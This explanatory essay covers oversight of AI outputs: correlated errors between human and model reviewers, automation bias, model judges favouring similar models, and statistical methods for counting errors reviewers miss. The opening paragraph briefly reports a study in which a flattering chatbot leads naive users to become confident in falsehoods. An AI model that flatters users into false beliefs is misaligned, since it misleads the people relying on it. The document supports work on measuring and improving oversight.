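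The title makes the danger to ideal reasoners sound greater than it is. The high rates occur among naive users, who reason soundly but misunderstand the chatbot. Probability theory implies that at most about one in 99 informed users can ever become 99% sure of the falsehood, averaged over all the levels of flattery they consider possible. That could still be a lot of people if a billion use the product. The simulated users also get information only from the chatbot, whereas a reviewer can look things up.

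### Research that finds nothing

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether looking things up helps people check a model's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, now an old model, and knew that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer.

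GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. After their research, participants in both groups were right on about 35, slightly fewer than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. The suggestions made no significant difference overall. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Their written comments suggest why. Many took finding nothing against the answer as a reason to believe it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

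In a single case, it can be reasonable to become more confident in an answer after finding nothing against it. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, by mistake, for 5% of right ones. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises the odds that the answer is right from 3 to 1 to about 4 to 1. But finding a contradiction should lower them to 1 to 2. Across all the wrong answers, the drops should outweigh the rises, lowering the average odds from 3 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1 (on the logarithmic scale that Recchia and colleagues used).

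Research should also lower reviewers' average confidence in wrong answers if they judge its strength correctly. Participants' average confidence in them rose, so they probably gave too much weight to searches that found nothing, or read what they found as support. The main reservation is that there were only 12 wrong answers, all on specialised subjects, and online material may have been misleading for some of them.

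### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Earlier research had been more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that part of the success came simply from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. On questions of academic knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so these results don't show that cross-examination did harm. The pattern did not appear on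 questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full and could not have known already.

The simple strategy can do better than either partner alone, even if the person has no skill at judging the model's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right, both on those 20 and on the other 80. Together they get 76 right. The person corrects six of the model's 30 errors, all on questions they could have answered alone, and accepts the other 24.

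Now suppose a better model gets 90 right, including all 20 that the person knows. The pair also gets 90, and the person's catch rate has fallen from 20% to zero.

Recchia and colleagues tested people who talked with a model about questions they were unlikely to know the answers to. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while the participants were right 69% of the time. A second group first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

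## Does a second checker help?

Two reviewers who each miss three errors in ten would together miss only 9% of errors if their misses were independent. The real share is usually higher, because the two people tend to miss the same errors. Engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s, when some of them hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program.

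### Why separate checkers miss the same errors

Airbus put separately written programs in the flight controls of its A320, so that if one program had a fault, another could still work. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such programs tend to fail together even if the teams who write them never speak to each other. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. On any particular input, the programs of two teams picked at random fail independently. But some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Failures are independent overall only if every input is equally difficult.

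The same reasoning applies to reviewers, with errors in place of inputs. If two checkers are alike and work separately,

share of errors both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate.

The variance is the average squared distance between each error's miss rate and the average miss rate. It is zero if all errors are equally hard to catch, and it grows as their miss rates become more uneven.

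Suppose half of a model's errors are wrong sums, which a checker misses 10% of the time, and half are omissions, which a checker misses 50% of the time. The average miss rate is 30%, and both rates are 20 percentage points from it, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. Two checkers together therefore miss 0.3² + 0.04 = 0.13, or 13%, of errors. The table adds a third checker and assumes that each checker also rejects 5% of correct claims at random.

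| Number of checkers | Errors that all of them miss | The same, if misses were independent | Omissions as a share of missed errors | Likelihood ratio of the latest pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 83% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 13% | 9% | 96% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 2.7% | 99% | 2.0 |

Each checker removes most of the wrong sums, so the errors left for the next one are harder to catch. The second checker is exactly as skilled as the first but misses 43% of the errors that reach them. If the odds that a claim is right start at 9 to 1, a reader who treats three passes as independent evidence will raise them to 286 to 1, when the correct figure is 122 to 1.

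A second reviewer helps least with the errors that are hardest to catch. The reviewer of the invented models A, B and C misses 5% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones, and accepts 20 of model A's errors per 1,000 claims. If a similar colleague's misses were independent, only 4 errors would get past both of them, but 13 do, because both tend to miss the subtle ones. For model B, adding the colleague reduces the number of accepted errors from 65 to 51. For model C, the number falls from 32 to 26, as independence predicts, because all of model C's errors are equally hard to catch, but the colleague still misses four out of five of them.

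Assuming that failures are independent is most misleading when they are rare and concentrated in a few kinds of input. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an invented example in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs, nearly all of them of two kinds. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many, so writing the software twice removes only about a third of the failures.

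### Checkers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another. For two checkers A and B, the formula becomes

share of errors both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance of their miss rates.

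The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same errors. It is negative if B tends to catch the errors that A tends to miss, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. The table shows four pairs of checkers for the same even mix of wrong sums and omissions.

| A misses (sums, omissions) | B misses (sums, omissions) | B's average miss rate | Both miss | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
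| 10%, 50% | 10%, 50% | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 10%, 50% | 50%, 10% | 30% | 5% | 9% |
| 10%, 50% | 95%, 40% | 67.5% | 14.8% | 20.3% |
| 5%, 65% | 65%, 5% | 35% | 3.3% | 12.3% |

Replacing a similar second checker with an equally good one that is strong on omissions cuts the share of missed errors from 13% to 5%. In the third row, B has the opposite weakness to A, but it misses so many errors of every kind that it helps less than a second copy of A would. In the last row, both checkers are worse on average than the pair in the first row, yet together they let through a quarter as many errors, so choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the wrong pair.

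Littlewood and colleagues doubt that negative covariance is very useful in practice, since they see no way to justify assuming it in a real project. They do expect two different methods to do better than the same method used twice, provided that both are equally reliable, but the size of the improvement has to be measured.

Keeping people apart also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against using separately written versions of the 777's software because doing so would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, two reviewers who may not confer can't share what they know, and if both have misunderstood what the work was for, their separate approvals won't reveal it.

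### One objection or a majority?

So far, a single objection has been enough to stop a claim. This rule catches the most errors, but false alarms add up. Three checkers who each reject 5% of correct claims will together reject about 14% of them.

A team could instead accept whatever two out of three checkers approve, which cuts the false alarm rate to 0.7%. An error with miss rate m then gets through with probability

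3m² − 2m³.

In the example, a majority vote among three reviewers lowers the miss rate for wrong sums from 10% to 2.8%, but leaves it at 50% for omissions. Voting raises the miss rate for errors that most reviewers miss. One reviewer accepts 80% of model C's errors, but three reviewers voting would accept 90%.

Voting works well when most errors are caught by most checkers. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Reliability varied a lot, though, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

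### A computer that reads mammograms

In the theory, checkers don't influence each other. Someone who sees a computer's verdict before giving their own is no longer a separate checker. Some of the best evidence about what happens then comes from breast cancer screening. The computer marks areas of an X-ray that may show cancer, and a specialist, called a reader, decides whether to recall the patient for tests.

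Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied the theory to this pair in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. The makers intended readers to study the film before looking at the computer's marks. A cancer would then go unnoticed only if both missed it, and the covariance formula would apply. But readers may look at the film and the marks together, and may take an unmarked area as a sign that nothing is there. Strigini and colleagues therefore used two miss rates for the reader, one for cancers that the computer marks and one for cancers that it doesn't. They illustrated this with invented figures that they considered realistic in size.

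| | Easy cancers (90% of cases) | Difficult cancers (10% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fails to mark it | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the computer marks it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the computer doesn't | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

With these figures, readers miss 18.9% of all cancers. If the designers made the computer ten times less likely to fail on easy cancers, readers would still miss 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are a ninth as common, would lower the figure to 17.1%. It helps more there because the computer is more likely to fail on a difficult cancer, and its failure changes the reader's decision more. If the computer never failed, readers would still miss 16.6%, unless they also got better at judging what it marked.

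Real readers seem to do worse when the computer misses something. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases that included 30 cancers, 20 of which the computer had failed to mark correctly. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cancers were just hard to see, the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without the computer's marks. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for those the computer had missed. Because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, they could not assign readers at random, and the groups may have differed in skill.

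A larger trial avoided that problem by having 50 readers judge the same 180 cases both with and without the computer. It found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the data by reader skill and cancer difficulty. The computer raised the 44 less skilled readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six most skilled readers' rate for the 15 most difficult cancers by 14.5 points.

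The size of that drop is uncertain because it amounts to about 13 of 90 readings, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose where to divide the readers and the cancers after looking at the data. But the direction makes sense, because the most skilled readers could find cancers that the computer overlooked and so had the most to lose by relying on it. A hospital that looked only at the average would have concluded that the computer made no difference.

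### People and models on the same questions

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's errors overlap with a language model's and how that overlap changes when a model helps them. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three raters judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

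People working without assistance were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items.

Both were wrong on the remaining 22.0%, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors had been independent. Still, people complemented a model better than another model did. The correlation between errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide, was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

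Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini broke the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could then edit.

| | Unaided | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers: accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
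| Sonnet's possible answers: accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's part-answers: accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's part-answers: accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because the assisted raters did better on the items that the model got right. But an organisation that already has the model's answers needs people only to catch the wrong ones, and the assisted raters caught about two fifths fewer of those. The share of items that both Sonnet and the people got wrong rose from 22.0% to about 27.6%.

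We can express this as the value of a pass by treating a person's agreement with the model as approval. If every item had been a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers always match, agreement from unaided people would have multiplied the odds that Sonnet was right by about 1.2, and agreement from people Sonnet had helped by about 1.05. The real ratios should be higher, because many items had more than two possible answers, so a person and Sonnet could both be wrong and still disagree. But Sonnet's help clearly made a person's agreement weaker evidence that Sonnet was right.

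Offering raters alternative answers didn't help much. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16% on a test about human values. With Gemini's method, raters mostly reviewed what the model had already filled in. On one set of questions, the model supplied answers to 96% of the parts.

The comparison between assisted and unaided raters was observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change. The assistants also worked without web search on two sets of questions where the models in the comparison had used it. Shi and colleagues selected tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so people may have fewer chances to correct a model in ordinary work. These results are still a reason not to measure assistance only by overall accuracy, though which forms of help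 leave people's own judgement intact is a separate question.

Even when the answers are independent, someone has to choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers. In each, a rule chose the person's answer or the model's, usually according to how confident each one was. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. Disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one, so it is mainly useful as a reason to investigate further.

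### Models checking models

Hiring a second person is expensive, so developers increasingly have one model check another. Whether this helps depends on the same covariance, and models have more in common than people do because they learn from much of the same text and developers train them in similar ways.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will mostly agree just by being right. Their measure takes the agreement observed and compares it with the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

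similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

One study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes. Question difficulty explains little of this trend. Even if more accurate models fail only on the hardest questions, mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

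Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a more accurate Llama model. The pattern extended beyond model families, and every judge favoured models whose mistakes were like its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A developer can't avoid this bias just by preventing models from judging their own work.

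These results are correlations, the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found similar overlap in much newer systems. It compared language models with Jev, a product that reads a piece of work and returns a probability for each possible verdict, with no reasoning. Despite this difference in design, when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%.

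Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model therefore added little. Even when the researchers used the right answers to choose the cut-off, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may be differences in taste, since "right" here meant matching human ratings, and the models tended to mark more harshly than people did. When rating essays and dialogues, models can agree with one another and disagree with people without making a factual mistake.

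Developers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested that advice on 15 models from five families, each judging the same true and false claims. They looked at how often two models both accepted a false claim:

share of false claims both accept = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁)) · √(m₂(1 − m₂)),

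where m₁ and m₂ are the models' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. This is the covariance formula again, with the covariance written in terms of the correlation.

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' verdicts it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and ρ is 0.36, both miss the same 9.8% of errors. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but replacing one checker with another that misses 15% reduces it about as much, to 8.1%.

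When a typical pair of models both accepted a claim, it was false between 8% and 37% of the time on three of the datasets. Half of all the claims were false, so these rates don't apply to ordinary output. The models also had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, and they judged fixed claims instead of each other's writing. A strong model with time to reason should miss fewer errors, but its remaining errors may overlap more with those of other models if the trend Goel and colleagues found has continued.

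Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models both do this, they share an error. The method can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent, which also makes these cases look the most like a correct verdict.

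### Counting the same evidence twice

Even when a reviewer and a model each judge a claim well, the reviewer can make a mistake in combining their opinions. Suppose the reviewer has three pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds that the claim is true, so together they multiply the odds by 8. The model also has three such pieces and reports the same figure, but two of them are ones the reviewer already had. There are only four different pieces, so the odds should rise by a factor of 16. A reviewer who multiplies 8 by 8 gets 64, because this counts the two shared pieces twice. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

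Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when it makes people less accurate than they would be alone. In their model, a worker and an AI each hold some evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. The worker's trust, β, is the weight they give the AI's evidence, where 1 means full weight. For workers who ignore the overlap, a more capable AI can lower joint accuracy if

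λ > 1 − β/2.

Counting the AI's evidence in full can make a worker less accurate if they already have more than half of that evidence. Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time alone, and the AI has no evidence that the worker lacks. The worker should ignore the AI. If they count its evidence in full instead, their accuracy falls to 79.2% with an AI that is right 60% of the time, and to 78.6% with a better one that is right 69% of the time. The better AI does more harm because it repeats more of the worker's evidence, so the worker gives that part too much weight compared with the rest. If the AI is as good as the worker, it has all the same evidence, and the worker's accuracy returns to 80%.

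These losses are small, and correlation neglect distorts the worker's confidence more than their answers. When the AI has exactly the same evidence, a worker who counts it twice gives the same answers but mistakes odds of 4 to 1 for 16 to 1, so they feel 94% sure when they should feel 80% sure. For a reviewer deciding whether a claim is safe to act on, that difference can matter more than a percentage point of accuracy.

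Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone did better than people working with it. Giving GPT-4o's evidence the right weight would have gained them about 2.6 points, while the gain for Llama would have been close to zero.

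Too little trust can partly protect people from double counting. At a trust of 0.285, a better AI starts to lower accuracy only if the overlap is above 86%, compared with 50% at full trust. Persuading people to trust a model more could therefore make them less accurate if they already have most of the evidence it offers. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues both trusted the AI too little and double counted.

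The data are much better evidence of undertrust than of correlation neglect. To tell whether people allow for overlap, Kong and colleagues needed to measure whether they gave less weight to an AI that shared more of their evidence, but the experiment had too little overlap to measure this well. Both models are old, and people may have learned to give newer ones more weight.

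## How can the errors nobody noticed be counted?

A record of caught errors doesn't show whether the model makes few errors or the reviewer misses many. To estimate how many were missed, somebody has to plant errors and see how many the reviewer catches, compare the errors several reviewers find, or audit claims the reviewer has already accepted. Planting errors and comparing reviewers take less work than auditing, but both can badly undercount the missed errors when the model's errors are mostly of the kind reviewers miss.

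### Planting errors

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, credit the idea of planting errors to Mills, who proposed it for software in 1972. One member of a testing team adds errors to a program and another looks for errors of any kind. If the tester finds 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%. If they also find 16 errors that were not planted, the program probably had 20 of these to begin with, so four remain.

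The same reasoning works when the reviewer also raises false alarms. If a model's error rate is e and the reviewer has a catch rate of d and a false alarm rate of f, the share of claims they flag is

q = e·d + (1 − e)·f.

Solving for the error rate gives

e = (q − f) / (d − f).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, named after two researchers who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

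Suppose a reviewer flags 2% of a model's claims, raises no false alarms and catches 80% of planted errors. Dividing 2% by 80% gives an estimated error rate of 2.5%. But if the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors the model makes on its own, the true rate is 10%. The corrected figure is hardly more accurate than the raw one, and people may trust it more because of the correction.

When errors are rare, the false alarm rate matters as much as the catch rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to a model that judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. At those rates, the correction leaves a raw figure of 20% virtually unchanged but lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2%.

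A false alarm rate estimated from too few examples can make a corrected error rate meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried to correct the rates at which models recommended items missing from a catalogue. On one dataset, the labelled sample contained only three missing items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

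Planted errors can show how well one reviewer finds natural errors but be useless for testing another. Aurigemma and Panko compared how well people and error-checking software found 97 natural errors in 44 spreadsheets made by students. People found 56% of them, about the same share as in earlier studies with planted errors. In one of those earlier studies, similar tools had detected between 27% and 84% of planted errors. Here, five judges assessed whether each of two tools had usefully flagged each natural error, and only 5 of their 970 verdicts were yes.

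The likely reason is that 84% of the natural errors were planning mistakes. The student had the wrong calculation in mind before typing anything, so the cell contained an ordinary formula. Earlier experimenters had mostly planted faults that the tools were designed to find. Correcting the software's count using a catch rate of 80% would have meant multiplying it by 1.25, when the correct factor was nearly 200. The comparison is harsh because it left out the tools' other functions, such as maps of a spreadsheet's structure. Aurigemma and Panko also cite evidence that planting errors has worked for estimating how many easy errors remain in software, but not how many hard ones do.

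A partial remedy is to plant several kinds of error and measure the catch rate for each. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) did this with scientific papers, and one AI reviewer caught 35.4% of the planted experimental errors but only 10.0% of the planted reasoning errors. If that reviewer correctly flagged 2% of a model's claims as wrong, the model's error rate would be about 5.6% if all its errors were experimental and 20% if they were all reasoning errors. A better estimate requires knowing how common each kind is among the errors the model makes naturally. Reviewers can't learn this by counting the errors they have already caught, because the kinds that are easy to catch are overrepresented among them.

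Planting errors can also change how well people review. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a batch full of planted ones will make a reviewer look better than they are in ordinary work. Planted errors should be unannounced and rare enough that the reviewer has no reason to become more alert.

### Borrowing a catch rate from another model

A reviewer's catch rate, measured once on real errors from one model, can sometimes be applied to the next model. For a language model acting as judge, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased even if the new model differs in accuracy from the old one, as long as the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same. They consider it plausible that these rates stay the same because evaluators normally use the same judge with the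 same instructions.

But the same judge can have different catch rates for different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One of the judges, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's catch rate minus its false alarm rate (d − f) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

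The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma about 13 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models with the same catch rate and false alarm rate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction made a wrong answer worse, and nothing in the interval revealed the problem. The formula divides by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate (d − f), so when that difference is small, any mismatch between the two models' rates causes a large error in the result.

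Lee and colleagues' condition does not hold when hidden errors are a concern. If a new model's errors are subtler, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them, so estimating the total from the old catch rate will make the model look better than it is.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

Planting isn't needed if two people review the same work separately. In 1975, the mathematician George Pólya considered two proofreaders who find a and b errors in a text, with c errors on both lists. If they work independently, the first should find the same share of the second's errors as of all errors, so c/b is about a/N, where N is the total. The total is therefore

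N ≈ a·b / c.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that this estimate is likely to be close to the true number of errors when the proofreaders work independently and the text contains many errors. Biologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many of those turn up in a second catch. Software engineers adopted the method to decide whether a document needs another inspection, as Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) explain in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*.

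The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If some are easier, both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. The table shows the average result for 100 errors.

| 100 errors | Each reviewer finds | Both find | At least one finds | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer misses 30% of every kind | 70 | 49 | 91 | 100 |
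| Half wrong sums (10% missed), half omissions (50% missed) | 70 | 53 | 87 | 92 |
| Model B: 20 obvious (5% missed), 80 subtle (80% missed) | 35 | 21 | 49 | 58 |
| Sums and omissions, reviewers with opposite weaknesses | 70 | 45 | 95 | 109 |

The two reviewers find 49 of model B's errors between them. The formula gives an estimate of about nine more, but 51 actually remain. Errors that neither reviewer could ever find don't affect the estimate, because all three counts would stay the same even if the model made a thousand more of them.

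The estimate can also be too high, as in the last row, when each reviewer tends to find what the other misses. This could easily happen with a person and an AI system. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers.

False alarms push the estimate up too. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where mistakes in reading DNA samples create "ghost" animals that nobody ever catches again. A correct claim that one reviewer wrongly flags has the same effect, so somebody should confirm each reported error before counting it.

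### More reviewers and better formulas

Statisticians have developed versions of capture–recapture that allow some errors to be harder to find than others. A common one, the *jackknife*, uses the errors that only one reviewer found as a clue to how many nobody found. In its simplest form, with k reviewers,

estimated total = errors found + (k − 1)/k × errors that exactly one reviewer found.

For model B's 100 errors, this gives an average of about 63 with two reviewers, 80 with three and 92 with four. Additional reviewers help because each may find some of the subtle errors, and most of those found appear on only one list.

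Tests on real inspections agree that two reviewers are too few. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of capture-recapture was accurate enough and all substantially underestimated the number of defects. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) recommended the jackknife, as did most of the evaluations reviewed by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. But Briand and colleagues warn that even the best version occasionally produced extreme errors, which makes any single estimate hard to trust.

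A bad estimate can also look normal. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all three incomplete logs. In one simulation, when one log could not record an action, the other logs' records of it were a fifth more likely to be lost. The method's 95% intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, though they were barely wider than before.

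Having four experts review every document would be expensive. Using four AI reviewers instead would be cheap, but models often share mistakes, and capture–recapture can't count an error that all of them are bound to miss.

### Auditing what the reviewer accepted

An audit avoids these assumptions by checking a random sample of claims against ground truth. The sample has to include claims that reviewers accepted, because the missed errors are among them.

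Medical researchers learned this from studies of diagnostic tests. Doctors are more likely to order an invasive follow-up, such as a biopsy, for patients whose first test was positive. If researchers judge the first test using only patients who had the follow-up, they leave out many of the people whose disease it missed, and the test looks more sensitive than it is. Researchers call this *verification bias*, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983.

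Suppose model B makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer rejects 80 claims, 35 of them wrong, and accepts the other 920, 65 of them wrong. An expert then checks all 80 rejected claims and a random fifth of the accepted ones. The expert should find the 35 errors among the rejected claims and about 13 more in the sample. Each error in the sample represents five among all the accepted claims, so the estimated total is 35 + 65 = 100 errors, and the reviewer's estimated catch rate is 35%. Counting only the 48 errors the expert found would put the catch rate at 73%.

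The correction works because the expert chose at random which accepted claims to check. Checking only the ones that looked suspicious would probably have turned up more errors per hour, but the expert could not have used that count to estimate the total among all accepted claims.

Verification bias may explain why studies disagree about tools that find spreadsheet errors. The tools in Aurigemma and Panko's study caught almost nothing, but in a study of 50 business spreadsheets, automated tools accounted for about 80% of the errors found. That study counted only errors found by the tools or by a fairly quick human inspection. If both missed most of the planning mistakes, the tools would look much better than they were.

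Lawyers face the same problem when they search a company's files for evidence. Reviewers or software discard most of the documents as irrelevant, and an *elusion test* checks a random sample of the discarded ones. Suppose the lawyers hand over 10,000 relevant documents and discard a million, and 1% of the discarded sample turns out to be relevant. Even that 1% means they missed about 10,000 relevant documents, about half of the total.

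Auditors should also work without seeing the reviewer's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards it. An auditor influenced this way will miss some of the errors the reviewer missed.

### How many claims to audit

If an audit of n randomly chosen claims finds no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the *rule of three*. It follows because, if a share e of claims is wrong, the chance that all n are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. For an audit of 300 claims, the limit is about 1% with no errors, 1.6% with one error and 2.6% with three.

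A small audit can reveal a problem. About 7% of model B's accepted claims are wrong, so a random audit of 30 of them has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. Showing that errors are rare takes many more checks. Someone who needs odds of 100 to 1 that an accepted claim is correct before acting on it would need to audit roughly 300 accepted claims in a row without finding an error.

The rule of three assumes that claims are right or wrong independently. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found no errors in 178 claims by an AI code-review system. The rule would put the limit at 1.7%. Kwon calculated a reference figure of 2.1% but declined to treat it as a limit on the true error rate. The claims came from repeated runs on only eight test cases, and some had not been fully checked. If claims about the same case tend to be right or wrong together, they provide less evidence than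 the same number of independent claims. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each case, the 178 claims would provide as much evidence as about 57 independent ones, and the limit would be above 5%.

Kwon also tested the scoring method on 12 fabricated claims, and it rejected all of them. By the same rule, that result is compatible with a catch rate as low as 75%, so an audit can't be treated as ground truth just because it passed a test this small.

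### Sorting claims by how easy they are to check

An auditor can learn more from the same number of checks by dividing claims into groups, or *strata*, and sampling each separately. Suppose reviewers have accepted 10,000 claims. Anyone could check 8,000 of them with a quick lookup, and 0.5% of these are wrong. The other 2,000 depend on judgement, and 10% of these are wrong. Overall, 2.4% of the claims are wrong.

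A simple random audit of 300 claims would include only about 60 of the harder ones, and its estimate of the overall rate would typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points. If the auditor instead checks 150 claims from each group, the typical error falls to about 0.7 points. A simple random audit would need about 520 claims to match that. The larger sample of harder claims also gives a better estimate for that group, which is usually the one people worry about.

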